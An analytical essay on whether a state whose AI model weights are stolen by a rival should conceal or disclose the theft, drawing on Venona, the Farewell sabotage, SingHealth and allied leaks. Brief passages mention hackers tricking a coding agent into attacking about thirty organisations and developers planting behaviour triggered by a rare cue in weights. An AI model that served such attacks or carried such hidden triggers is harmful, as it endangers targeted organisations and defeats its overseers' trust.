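# Concealing a stolen AI model when the thief is the rival state

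## Stolen model weights and the victim's choice between silence and disclosure

An AI model is stolen when someone copies its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, without authorisation. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. When a rival state steals the weights, this section calls that state the thief and the state whose developer lost them the victim; any state could be either. The victim's government has to decide whether to tell its allies, its own public or the rest of the world. Silence can hide the theft from them but not from the thief, which already knows. Governments have faced the same decision over hacked databases and other stolen secrets, and have often kept quiet.

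### What a copy of the weights is worth

A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its numbers, called weights, until its outputs are good. The finished weights of a large model run to terabytes and are expensive to produce. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that drew up a widely used scale for protecting weights, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, though both figures are long outdated. A thief avoids the training and, by RAND's account, needs only two more things to use the weights. One is the computing power to run the model, which at the time cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The other is the architecture, the structure the developer fixed before training, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights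 themselves.

The thief mainly gains the ability to use the model without supervision. A developer that serves a model over the internet can watch for abuse, close accounts and train the model to refuse some requests. The developer loses these controls when the thief runs a copy on its own machines, and the thief can keep training the copy until it stops refusing. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a quick blog post listing motives, mentions mass surveillance and weapons development as uses for a model that no longer refuses requests. Banerjee sees more value in stealing a model that its developer has not yet released, if that model speeds up AI research. Resale looks less promising. Other states might pay $100 million or more, but perhaps not if freely downloadable models are only a couple of months behind. The thief can also study the copy, though Banerjee expects it to learn the architecture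 and little else about how the developer built the model.

Stealing a model's weights does not give the thief the chips to run it. A thief that is short of computing power can run the model for its own analysts but not for a mass market, which is why Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access. The weights also don't include the training data and methods, so a thief with only the weights cannot simply produce the successor, and its copy becomes outdated as the developer builds better models. But Banerjee remarks that intruders who can take the weights have probably taken many of the training secrets as well. A stolen model that is good at AI research could also help the thief build the next one.

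Distillation differs from stealing weights, although officials and journalists often call it theft too. It means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher", which copies some of the teacher's abilities without taking its weights. The law and policy site Just Security explains that the technique is well established and often legitimate; the campaigns that became public in February 2026 were adversarial because they relied on fraudulent accounts and deliberate evasion of the developers' defences. *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google likewise describes such extraction as coming through ordinary access routes, not network intrusions. The warning that three US agencies issued about China-based AI companies in September 2026, reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*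 (Townsend, 2026), was also about distillation. The difference matters for secrecy because a thief of weights has the original model, while a distiller has its own model, improved by an amount that Just Security notes outsiders can hardly measure.

Theft also differs from open release, in which a developer publishes its weights for anyone to download. The effect on safeguards is similar, since strangers can alter an openly released model as freely as a stolen one. But a developer that releases its weights has no loss to conceal and, as RAND points out, no reason to guard particular copies afterwards.

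### The missing case

As of early December 2026, no government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best of its day. RAND counts one leak of such a model, arguably two: a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither leak is known to have been a state operation. According to Mitchell's February 2026 account, Google had not observed direct attacks on frontier models.

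A lack of known thefts is weaker evidence than it looks, because outsiders can't distinguish a theft that the victim has hidden or never noticed from no theft at all. Security at OpenAI and Anthropic is also not very good. In *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Faisal (2026) relays a Financial Times story of 4 December that put both companies at or just below level 3 of 5 on RAND's security scale. Level 3 keeps out criminal syndicates but does not reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But Anthropic had written in August that state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws were "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and that no frontier developer met that standard.

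A state could probably steal a model's weights, but there is no known case of one doing so. Any argument about hiding a stolen model therefore rests on theory and on related cases, chiefly espionage and ordinary cyber intrusions. It also has to allow for how a model differs from a warship's plans or a database.

### Two holders of the secret

Speaking of "the victim" keeping quiet is a simplification, because the developer will often learn of an intrusion before its government does and may not tell the government.

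Something like this happened in Singapore in 2018, when intruders copied patient data from SingHealth, the country's largest health-care provider. Staff at IHiS, the separate public-sector agency that ran SingHealth's computers, noticed failed attempts to get in as early as 11 June. But Pinsent Masons (2018), a law firm that followed the inquiry, reported that senior management heard nothing until the night of 9 July. The health ministry and the national cyber agency heard the next day. The intruders had already taken the data between 27 June and 4 July. Mothership's *SingHealth cyber attack COI* (2018) quotes one manager who received the warnings but did not pass them on. He told the inquiry he had asked himself, "If I report the matter, what do I get?" and decided that he would just have more people chasing him for updates.

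That case involved no grand strategy, and IHiS was part of the public health system. A private AI company also has customers and investors to consider, so its motives for delay are, if anything, stronger.

A government can also keep the secret from the developer. Suppose an intelligence service learns from a source abroad that a foreign laboratory is running a copy of an American or Chinese model. Telling the company means telling engineers, lawyers and perhaps a board, any of whom might talk and put the source in danger. If the service says nothing, the company will go on guarding weights it has already lost. Whether the government or the developer keeps the secret, the other cannot take part in the decision about disclosure and may undermine it by accident.

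### Four responses to one theft

An imagined theft makes the choices easier to compare. A developer in the victim state has trained a model that it uses in-house but has not released. Intruders copy the weights over six weeks. In the seventh week the developer notices, takes its research computers offline for four days to shut the intruders out, and then tells its government. A month later the victim's intelligence service hears from a source inside one of the thief's state laboratories that the laboratory is running the copy. The developer has outside investors, and an allied government uses its older models. The victim and the thief are about to open talks on limits to AI. Outsiders have seen only the four days offline, because copying the weights left the developer's own model in place.

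If no disclosure law decides the matter, the victim can choose how much to reveal. Baram (2021), in *Why Do Governments Reveal Cyber Intrusions?*, distinguishes four strategies: full concealment, partial concealment, disclosure without attribution (a finding of who did it), and disclosure with attribution.

Full concealment spares a government the obligation to respond. Baram, a scholar of cyber conflict, argues that it lets the state contain the attack without escalation, preserves the existing relationship with the attacker, avoids public alarm and denies the attacker any glory. It can also help counter-intelligence, because if the intruders believe that nobody has noticed them, the victim can watch how they work and feed them false material. In the imagined theft, the developer and the government would both say nothing, the talks would open on schedule, and the source would go on reporting.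 The counter-intelligence benefit is doubtful here, though, because the intruders lost their access when the computers went offline and may well have concluded that they had been discovered.

In partial concealment, the state admits damage that has already become visible but gives it another cause. Sommer and Baram, in *The Blame Game*, an outline of their research on the subject, imagine a national blackout that the government blames on a technical failure. Real examples are hard to find. Baram offers the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with an oil tanker as a possible example, but the US Navy and Cyber Command found no evidence of a cyberattack, so the case mostly shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell. Stolen weights fit this category awkwardly because there is no damage to explain. The victim would instead need a cover story for its own reaction, so the developer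 might blame the four days on a cooling fault. If that lie came out, it would look worse than silence.

Singapore disclosed the SingHealth breach but never publicly named the attacker. The government announced the intrusion on 20 July 2018, ten days after learning of it, in a joint statement, the Ministry of Health's *SingHealth's IT System Target of Cyberattack* (2018). Attackers had copied the personal particulars of about 1.5 million patients, along with information on medicines dispensed to some 160,000 of them, and had repeatedly targeted the records of the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong. The statement ruled out casual hackers and criminal gangs. A committee of inquiry then sat for 22 days, mostly in public. In August the responsible minister, S. Iswaran, said that agencies were highly confident who the attackers were but did not have enough evidence for legal action, The Express Tribune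 reported. In January 2019 he told parliament "we know the identity of the attacker" but declined to go further, in a speech published as the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019). The name appears only in the classified version of the committee's findings, but the attacker could learn from the speech that Singapore had identified it.

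Baram and Sommer (2019), in *Strategic Decision-Making During Cyber Conflict*, think Singapore's government disclosed the theft because of two worries. The attacker might use the stolen data to get more information about citizens, and if the attacker or an outsider broke the news first, the government would look as though it had failed to protect people and then tried to hide it. They think the government withheld the attacker's name to protect intelligence sources and to avoid escalation with a state that Singapore trades with, which Baram later identified as China. All of this is inference from outside, since officials cited only national security and the national interest.

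Singapore's openness is also selective. In July 2025 another minister, K. Shanmugam, named a hacking group, UNC3886, but would not say whom it was linked to, although the security firm Mandiant had connected it to China. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Doorstop on Cybersecurity Incident by Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), he adds that the government discloses far fewer attacks than occur, so the SingHealth disclosure was an exception even in Singapore.

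Under the third strategy, the victim of the imagined theft would announce that a capable intruder had copied an unreleased model, without saying who did it. The ally and the investors would learn of the loss. The source in the laboratory would stay fairly safe, and nobody could demand retaliation against a state that the government had not named. The anonymity might not last, because few states have both the skill to steal such a model and the computing power to make much use of it, and newspapers would quickly identify a likely suspect.

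A victim that discloses the theft can also name the thief. Germany named an attacker on 6 September 2021, three weeks before a federal election, when it blamed Russian military intelligence for phishing attacks on German politicians. Baram notes that Germany could no longer stay silent, because the security company FireEye had written about the hackers in April. A government that names the attacker can brand it a violator of international norms, show that it can trace an intrusion, and gather allies; the European Union warned Russia later that month. Baram and Sommer add that the government also signals to the attacker that the victim, and now everyone else, knows what the attacker is doing. In the imagined theft, the victim would accuse the thief just before negotiating with it, and would face calls at home to respond. The victim would also have to explain how it knows, or ask to be believed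 without explaining, and the thief's security service would start looking for the source.

Baram's scheme was made for intrusions in general, where the attacker may want disruption, embarrassment or even publicity. When weights are stolen, the thief knows it has the copy, whichever of the four responses the victim chooses. One could argue that a silent victim must therefore be hiding the loss from somebody else, such as an ally that might stop sharing secrets, a legislature that might want resignations, or another foreign state that might try the same method. On this view, concealment should do little for the victim in its dealings with the thief, whereas a state that hides a dangerous accident in its own laboratory may be keeping its rival ignorant. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that a thief who knows it has the weights knows everything that matters. Baram's remark about deceiving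 an intruder suggests a problem with this assumption, because the thief may not know whether anyone has noticed the theft.

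## What the thief knows and what can still be hidden from it

### The argument in steps

The argument that a silent victim must be hiding its loss from someone other than the thief has three premises:

1. The thief knows that it holds the weights.
2. Nobody can hide from another party what that party already knows.
3. A victim that conceals the loss wants to keep somebody ignorant of it, and does not attempt the impossible.

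If premises 1 and 2 are true, the victim can't hide the loss from the thief. If premise 3 is also true, the victim must be hiding it from someone else.

Premise 2 is close to true by definition, since hiding a fact from someone means keeping them from knowing it. The exception is that people can lose knowledge by coming to doubt it. A thief with good reason to suspect its copy is fake no longer knows that it holds the real weights, even if the copy is genuine. The victim may be able to create such doubts, and American intelligence tried something similar with stolen technology in the 1980s.

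Premise 3 is weaker, because governments often keep secrets without choosing whom to keep them from. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired a US commission on government secrecy in the 1990s. In *Secrecy*, the history he wrote for it, he remarks that organisations treat secrets as assets and rarely share them except in exchange for something. So an agency that discovers a theft may say nothing out of habit. A victim that does not know who broke in may also try to hide the loss from a rival that turns out to be the thief.

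Premise 1, that the thief knows, would be the safest premise if the thief were a single burglar. But a state consists of agencies, contractors and officials who do not tell each other everything, so the premise may hold for only some of them.

### Loss, discovery and common knowledge

The thief knows the weights have been stolen as soon as it finishes copying them, but it may take months to learn that the victim has discovered the theft, or may never find out.

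If the thief knows that the victim has noticed the theft, it has second-order knowledge, meaning knowledge of what somebody else knows. The victim may know that the thief knows, the thief may know that too, and so on. If this continues without end, the discovery is common knowledge between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of a class of students who have each heard that the instructor will be late, but who may each think that nobody else knows. When one student says it aloud, they all learn that they all know, though they learn nothing new about the instructor.

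An official announcement of a theft would have the same effect on the thief, and so would a private message. If the victim's foreign minister privately confronts the thief's ambassador, the theft and its discovery can become common knowledge between the two governments while everyone else remains unaware.

The table sets out four cases. In all of them the thief knows that it has the weights.

| Case | What the victim knows | What the thief knows about the discovery | What everyone else knows | What the victim can still hide from the thief |
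|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim has not discovered the theft | Nothing | There is none, though the thief can't be sure of this | Nothing | Nothing about the theft, because it does not know of one |
| The victim has discovered the theft and the thief is unaware of this | The weights are gone | Nothing | Nothing, unless the victim confides in someone | The discovery itself, and everything the victim does because of it |
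| The victim has discovered the theft and the thief knows this | The weights are gone, and perhaps that the thief knows of the discovery | The victim has noticed | Nothing, unless one side talks | How it found out, how much it knows, and what it will do |
| The victim acknowledges the theft in public | The weights are gone, and everyone knows it | The victim has noticed, and everyone knows it | The weights are gone; who took them, if the victim says so | How it found out, how much it knows, and what it will do |

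The Soviet theft of atomic secrets was still close to undiscovered in July 1945, when President Truman told Stalin about the bomb. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), a collection of documents with a historical preface published by two American intelligence agencies, recounts that Stalin had long known of the project. At least four Soviet agents were reporting from the Los Alamos laboratory alone. American officials had been guarding the bomb from the Soviets, who had already stolen much of the secret. The officials had inferred that the Soviets were spying, but they did not know how much Moscow had obtained.

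Real cases will often fall between the rows, because knowledge comes in degrees. In the theft imagined earlier, the four days offline would make the thief suspect, but not be certain, that the developer had noticed. One theft can also belong in different rows for different facts. The thief might guess that the developer had noticed an intrusion but have no idea that the victim's government has a source inside the laboratory running the copy.

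The victim also needs to conceal that it knows who the thief is. When Singapore first announced the SingHealth theft, the attacker learned only that Singapore had noticed it. The minister's later statements revealed that the government also knew who was responsible.

### What silence can hide from the thief

A government may stay silent about a stolen model to keep the thief from learning that the theft has been discovered. The thief already knows that the weights are gone, but it would learn from an announcement that the victim has noticed. To hide its discovery, the government has to keep quiet about the loss as well. The thief's knowledge of the loss therefore doesn't show that the silence must be meant for other audiences.

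The victim may want to hide several things from the thief, including that it has discovered the theft and how it found out. In the imagined theft, revealing how it found out would endanger the source in the thief's laboratory.

The developer may also know more than the thief about the quality of the copy, because it built the model and has probably kept testing it since the theft. It may have found, for example, that the model makes a certain kind of error in chemistry or behaves badly after some months of further training. The thief would want these findings, and without them it would have to discover the problems itself.

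A stolen copy shows the thief what the developer could do on the day of the theft but very little about any successor trained since, so the thief has to guess how far ahead the victim is. The victim may want that guess to be high or low, depending on whether the successor is disappointing. The victim will also want to hide how it plans to respond, because a thief that expects sanctions or an attack on its computers can prepare for them.

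A defender of the original argument can accept all of this, because none of these things is the loss itself. The claim holds for the bare fact that the thief has the weights, and should be limited to that. The narrower claim is less exciting but still useful for checking the reasons officials give for silence. One can ask whether a reason would still apply if the thief knew that the victim had caught it. The wish to protect a source would still apply, but the wish to keep the thief off its guard would not. A government that still gives the second reason once the thief knows is either mistaken or has another audience in mind.

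The check is imperfect, because an admission rarely stops at the bare fact. Legislators ask how the government knows, courts want evidence, and journalists look for the details that officials left out. Even when the thief knows about both the theft and its discovery, a government might reasonably keep quiet for fear of revealing more. It is hard to say in general how much weight this risk deserves. The United States faced the question for about 45 years over the Venona programme.

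### Venona

Venona was an American codebreaking programme that uncovered Soviet spying. The Soviet Union had stolen American documents and bomb designs, which, unlike an AI model, it could not simply run on a computer.

The US Army began trying to decrypt Soviet diplomatic telegrams on 1 February 1943 at Arlington Hall in Virginia, having collected them since 1939. Soviet clerks turned each message into numbers with a codebook, then added random digits from a printed pad. The method is unbreakable if nobody uses a page of the pad twice. But in early 1942, with the German army deep inside the Soviet Union, the pads' manufacturers printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages. American analysts found places where two messages had used the same page, removed the random digits, and then had to reconstruct the codebook. On 20 December 1946 the linguist Meredith Gardner read a two-year-old telegram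 that listed the leading scientists of the atomic bomb project. The programme eventually translated about 2,900 messages, many of them only partially.

Moscow knew that it had spies in America, and at this stage secrecy was meant to keep it from learning that the Americans were identifying them. Keeping the secret made the spies harder to prosecute. In March 1949 the FBI arrested Judith Coplon, an analyst at the Justice Department and the first person it caught through a Venona lead. Its director, J. Edgar Hoover, or possibly someone above him, forbade the FBI's witnesses to mention the telegrams at her trial. The agent Robert Lamphere testified instead that the suspicion came from a confidential informant. Theodore Hall, who had passed on secrets from Los Alamos at the age of 19, never stood trial, probably because the prosecution would have had to reveal the programme. *Secrecy* explains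 that the KGB would learn whatever prosecutors told a jury.

The KGB was learning about the codebreaking anyway, through its agents. William Weisband, a Russian-speaking linguist who had been a Soviet agent since the 1930s, joined the Russian section at Arlington Hall in 1945, and Gardner remembered Weisband watching him extract the list of scientists. Benson and Warner think Weisband's first reports were probably sketchy, but that by 1947 he could have told Moscow that the Americans were reading KGB messages. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who also worked for Moscow, arrived in Washington in autumn 1949 as liaison to the Americans and received the translations as part of his job. That October, Moscow began warning agents who had dealt with the physicist Klaus Fuchs that they might have to flee through Mexico.

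Some historians date Moscow's first warning to 1944, when the White House aide Lauchlin Currie supposedly told Soviet contacts that the Americans were about to break a Soviet code. In *The Soviet Espionage Threat*, Theoharis (2002) doubts this, because the officer who set up the Russian section had not consulted the White House and the section had not yet deciphered anything to send there. The dispute matters little for the later years, because nobody seriously doubts what Weisband and Philby gave away.

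The table leaves out the period between Weisband's reports and the spring of 1950, when Moscow knew of the discovery and Washington did not know that Moscow knew. American officials were giving up prosecutions to protect a secret that Moscow already had. Moscow had to be careful about acting on what it knew, because a sudden flight of agents would have pointed to Weisband or Philby. A victim of model theft could likewise believe it is secretly watching the thief while the thief has a source in the investigation.

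It partly ended when another former agent told the FBI about Weisband in April 1950. The codebreaking agency suspended him in May. He refused to appear before a grand jury and got a year in prison for contempt, but the government never charged him with spying. "We knew that they knew," *Secrecy* says, adding that Moscow still could not tell how many messages the Americans had decoded, or which. Moscow could not do anything about the messages either, because it could not get them back, as NSA, the US codebreaking agency, points out in its history of the programme.

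The secret then lasted another 45 years. Apart from one overlooked remark in newspaper reports of 1948, Americans heard nothing about it until the 1980s, and the government released the first translations only on 11 July 1995. Moynihan's criticism concerns this later period. By 1950, he argues, the government had proof of a serious Soviet attack on American security, carried out with American help, while the country was bitterly divided over whether this had happened. Moscow knew or had guessed that the government had the proof. "Only the American public," he writes, "was denied this information." In a commentary soon after the release, summarised in History News Network's *Venona Ten Years Later* (2005), he suggested that publication in 1950 would have convinced the American left that the spying was real and prevented the excesses of McCarthyism.

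The second part of that is speculation, and Moynihan himself saw difficulties. The government knew only parts of the story, publication might have ruined innocent people, and many would have dismissed the telegrams as forgeries. Benson and Warner are kinder to the officials. They write that, with a war on in Korea, military and intelligence leaders almost certainly thought any codebreaking advantage too valuable to give up, "even if it was already known to Moscow." The Americans still had something to protect, because the Soviets did not know exactly which telegrams the Americans had read. An agent whose telegrams were still unread might feel safe or might run.

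The FBI's reasons were more mixed than that. In a 1956 internal memo described by History News Network, the bureau listed three reasons for keeping Venona out of the 1951 trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. It feared helping the Russians limit the damage to their spy networks, it expected half-decoded messages full of cover names to fail as evidence, and it did not want to get caught in a fight between Republicans and Democrats over Communism. Only the first reason concerned the thief, and it was much weaker by 1951. This is roughly what the restricted claim would predict. Once the thief knew it had been caught, most of the remaining reasons for silence were domestic.

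The secrecy also hampered the intelligence services themselves. In April 1951, almost a year after Weisband's suspension, a decoded telegram identified the British diplomat Donald Maclean as a Soviet agent. To avoid revealing Venona in public, the two governments began watching him for separate evidence, but he fled to Moscow in May.

It is unclear whether President Truman knew about Venona. Benson and Warner noted in 1996 that he kept denouncing the charges against people who appear in the telegrams, and concluded that either nobody had briefed him or he had not grasped what Venona meant. At Moynihan's request, the FBI searched its files and found a memo of 18 October 1949, which recorded that Admiral Earl Stone, who ran the codebreaking agency, had proposed telling Truman and the director of the CIA. General Carter Clarke had "vehemently disagreed". General Omar Bradley, the chairman of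 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sided with Clarke and said he would tell the president himself if the contents demanded it. The Washington Examiner's *The Origins of McCarthyism* says Bradley also wanted the FBI to make sure that the CIA's director did not find out. Moynihan took the memo as proof that Truman was never told.

Steven Aftergood, a researcher on government secrecy, thought this premature. *Did Truman Know about Venona?* (2000), a CIA article by Michael Warner, reports that in October 1950 Hoover learned that a telegram had identified Harry Dexter White, a former senior Treasury official, as a spy. Hoover wanted Truman to know, and on 17 October the FBI sent the news to the president's intelligence adviser, Sidney Souers, "in a carefully paraphrased form." Warner thinks the paraphrase left out the codebreaking. He found no trace of Venona at the Truman Library and guesses that Souers,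 with a crisis in Korea and an election days away, never raised the matter. He concludes that Truman probably did not know. But a conversation with Bradley would have left no written record, so the question remains open. If Moynihan is right, Stalin's intelligence service knew about Venona when Truman did not.

### The Farewell dossier

The Americans mostly used what they learned from Venona to catch spies. Thirty years later, when they discovered more stealing, they tried to use that knowledge against the thief while the stealing continued.

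In 1970 the Soviet leadership set up a KGB unit, Directorate T, to obtain Western technology that the country could not make or buy. Its officers abroad, known as Line X, joined trade delegations, set up dummy companies and recruited agents. One guest at a Boeing plant put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. A few American officials suspected an organised campaign but could prove nothing. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated what Line X brought in, gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents. The French called him Farewell. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him at a summit in Ottawa that July.

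The fullest account is *The Farewell Dossier*, a 1996 article by Gus Weiss, who took part in the events as a staff member of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy office. He reports that the documents named more than 200 Line X officers and that Line X had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its targets. The documents also listed the technology it still wanted. In January 1982 Weiss suggested to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the Americans supply the items on the list in versions that would pass inspection and fail later.

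By his account the CIA, the Pentagon and the FBI did this with help from American companies. Altered computer chips went into Soviet military equipment, defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory, and the Soviet space shuttle used a design that NASA had rejected. All of this depended on the Soviets not knowing that the Americans had caught them. The Americans gave up that advantage when Casey sent his deputy to warn the NATO governments. About 200 Soviet officers and their sources were expelled or exposed, which wrecked Line X in Europe. Presumably the Americans judged that stopping the thefts was by then worth more than continuing to sabotage what was stolen.

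Weiss also expected the operation to succeed even if somebody betrayed it and Moscow found out early, because the Soviets, "being a suspicious lot", would distrust everything that Line X had collected, including the genuine items. This is the loophole in premise 2. Moscow would know that it had a certain turbine or chip, but the Americans could make it doubt the item's quality.

It is well established that Vetrov's documents existed and that Line X collapsed, but the evidence for the sabotage is mainly the word of people who took part. Thomas Reed, a National Security Council official who also described the affair, said that there were no written memoranda from the deliberations. Weiss's claim that the Soviets never detected the programme is hard to check, and it is what a proud participant would say. Mikhail Leontyev, a KGB veteran, told a Russian newspaper that the service had checked its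 secret purchases thoroughly.

The most famous part, a pipeline explosion, is the least certain. Reed wrote in a 2004 memoir that the CIA had planted faulty software in the control system of a Siberian gas pipeline, and that in 1982 the software caused the largest non-nuclear explosion ever seen from space. Weiss mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but no explosion. Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the region that year, called the story rubbish in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. He remembered a fire in April 1982 and blamed builders who had neither weighted the pipe down in marshy ground nor added a bend to allow for temperature changes. He said that nobody was hurt and that workers rebuilt the damaged sections in a day.

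Pchelintsev is hardly neutral, but his account is specific. The National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) retells Reed's version as fact, with a date around Halloween, but then says that its researchers had found no primary source or government document for it. In *Story of Gus Weiss* (2020), the security writer Schneier doubts that sabotage caused the explosion, and even that there was one. It is safest to leave out the pipeline story, which isn't needed to argue that an undisclosed discovery is valuable.

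A victim of model theft would find the trick harder in some ways. It can swap the files only if it notices the intruders before they finish copying, or if they come back for the next version. The thief can also test a model privately for weeks before relying on it, whereas a turbine may run well until the day it fails. But testing mainly shows whether the model works, and it is much harder to rule out harmful behaviour that the developer trained to appear only on a rare cue.

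The victim might not need to alter anything. It could let the thief hear, perhaps through a double agent, that it had noticed the intruders in time and given them a doctored copy. The thief might then distrust a genuine copy, and if the developer had never released the model, the thief would have no public version to compare it with. The thief would then have the real weights without knowing they were real, and premise 1 would be false.

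### Who in the thief state knows what

A contractor or criminal group might steal the weights, hoping to sell them to the rival state. Until the group delivers them, it knows about the theft and the state does not, so the victim's silence might keep the rival government ignorant for a while. If the victim announced the theft, that government would learn that there was something to buy. Even after a sale, the state depends on what the sellers tell it. In the 1930s the KGB paid a freelance journalist for material from three sources in the US State Department. Theoharis, drawing on work in the KGB's files, relates that two of the sources were invented and that the journalist had been keeping their money. The KGB believed for some time that it had more sources than it did. Fake weights would be easier to expose than fake diplomats, but a group could still sell an older version as the latest,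 or sell the same copy to three governments and promise each that it was the only buyer.

The thief's intelligence service may have the weights without the diplomats who are negotiating limits on AI knowing about it. They may then deny the theft in good faith. Venona makes this plausible, because the Army kept the programme from the CIA until 1952, and Moynihan thinks the State Department almost certainly knew nothing. The victim can therefore hide the loss from part of the thief state, but it can't rely on this for long, because the service can brief the negotiators, or the leader who instructs them, whenever that seems useful. The victim usually won't know whether the service has done so, and an official who raises the theft in the talks may be revealing it to the other side's negotiators.

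If the victim blames the wrong state, premise 1 still holds for the real thief, which also learns that the victim has misread the evidence or is pretending to. More importantly, a victim that confronts the accused government tells an innocent rival that the victim's best model has leaked and that somebody else has it. The victim will think it has nothing to lose by doing this, because it believes that government already knows. A victim with two suspects has a similar problem, because silence can hide the loss from the innocent state but not from the thief, and the victim does not know which is which. The original argument therefore works only if the victim has identified the thief correctly.

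A thief is more likely to notice that its copy of a model is incomplete than that it is outdated. Developers store a large model in many files, and having nine-tenths of them does not give the thief a model that works nine-tenths as well. The thief will probably notice that files are missing, and may try again to steal them or try to train replacements for the missing parts. If it has a complete copy of an earlier version, it may notice nothing, because the model runs and is merely worse than the one the developer uses. The developer may know from its logs exactly which files were taken, and therefore which version the thief has. Announcing that intruders had taken only an obsolete version would reassure the public, but it would also prompt the thief to return for the current one.

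## Allies and other foreign states as the audience

A victim that hides a theft from its allies probably fears that they will trust it less with their own secrets. They might also leave it out of joint projects or insist on a say in how it guards what they share. The victim also worries about states that are not allies, since a second rival may want a copy of the model and a neutral country may be deciding whose AI to buy.

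### What an ally can do

In 2006–07 it emerged that a junior Japanese naval officer had copied secret details of Aegis, an American air-defence system for warships, onto a disc and passed it to fellow officers, who made their own copies. According to Hughes and Ogi's (2026) study of how Japan protects its secrets, the United States then held up radar parts for a Japanese destroyer, just as Japan was pressing to buy the F-22 stealth fighter. In 2007 Japan signed an agreement to give American secrets "substantially equivalent" protection, and in 2013 it passed a law on vetting people who handle classified information. The leak was not the only reason for these changes, as Hughes and Ogi trace the American demands behind them to plans for closer cooperation between the two armed forces.

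Such doubts can also affect later projects. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, describes Japan as an outlier in sharing intelligence with Australia and the United States, partly because of real and perceived weaknesses in its security. The Strategist's *Japan, AUKUS and cyberwarfare* (2024) argued that Japan had to improve its cyber defences before Australia, Britain and the United States could trust it with a deeper role in AUKUS, their military pact.

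Washington could put pressure on Japan because Japan depended on American weapons. If the victim is one of the leading AI states, its allies probably depend on it instead, and an ally that relies on the victim's models can hardly punish it by refusing to use them. The ally could still withhold intelligence if it doubted the victim's security. ISDP's *How DOGE could affect U.S.-Japan cyber intelligence sharing* suggests that Japan might become warier of sharing because of careless security at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, and the removal of key staff from American cyber agencies.

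Concealing the theft leaves an ally exposed to a model it doesn't know the rival has. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had tricked the company's coding agent into doing most of the work of attacking about thirty organisations. Anthropic could catch them because they were using its service. It could not monitor a stolen copy this way, so the targets would have to notice an attack themselves.

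An ally that knew of the theft could ask to use the same model to find and fix the flaws in its own systems before the thief's copy found them. How much this would help depends on the model. The AI-assisted campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords, which an ally should fix anyway. But Anthropic has reported that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, so a warning could help an ally a great deal if the thief had such a model.

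The ally may also learn of the theft later, from its own spies, a newspaper or the thief. It will then know that a friendly government hid the theft and left it exposed for months, and it may wonder what else that government has hidden. A victim that expects its ally to find out has little to gain by waiting to tell it.

### Klaus Fuchs

The case of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, is probably the best-known example of espionage harming an alliance. Fuchs fled from Germany to Britain in 1933, joined the British atomic project in 1941, and moved to the United States in 1943 to work on the bomb. After the war he became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the British nuclear research centre. Investigators identified him through Venona, the work of American codebreakers, so Britain had no chance to hide the affair from the United States. After several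 interviews with MI5, the British security service, he was arrested in February 1950 and sentenced on 1 March to 14 years in prison. The case is therefore more useful as evidence of what exposure can do to an alliance than as evidence about concealment.

Atomic cooperation between the United States and Britain was already weak. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* traces its decline from the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which the two countries pooled their work. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada promised to continue scientific exchange, although they already knew that investigators had uncovered a large Soviet spy network in Canada. The news became public in February 1946, while Congress was considering Senator Brien McMahon's bill on atomic energy, and it helped opponents of any sharing. The bill's section on "Dissemination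 of Information" became "Control of Information". The McMahon Act, which Truman signed that August, made passing on restricted atomic data punishable by death.

Britain secretly began its own bomb programme in January 1947. A later agreement, the modus vivendi, let it receive some technical information. In return, the Americans got more uranium and no longer needed British consent to use the bomb. The Pentagon doubted that Britain was a safe place for atomic plants. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain asked for full collaboration, including on weapons. The Americans were still debating how much to share when Fuchs was arrested.

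Congress reacted immediately. The Press (1950), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that Senator Eugene Millikin wanted "an inventory to see if we have any secrets left." Other members expected new opposition to sharing weapon secrets with Britain and Canada. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, later wrote that the talks with the two countries went into "a deep freezer from which they did not emerge in my time."

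Historians differ on how much this mattered. Brown writes that Fuchs's exposure ended the modus vivendi and "any small prospect of a joint program". *What's the Context?* (2020), a post on the British government's history blog, accepts that the talks stopped but says the fundamentals of atomic cooperation did not change. It adds that the Americans had spies of their own to explain, and that the two governments were already quarrelling over China, whose Communist government Britain had recognised in January.

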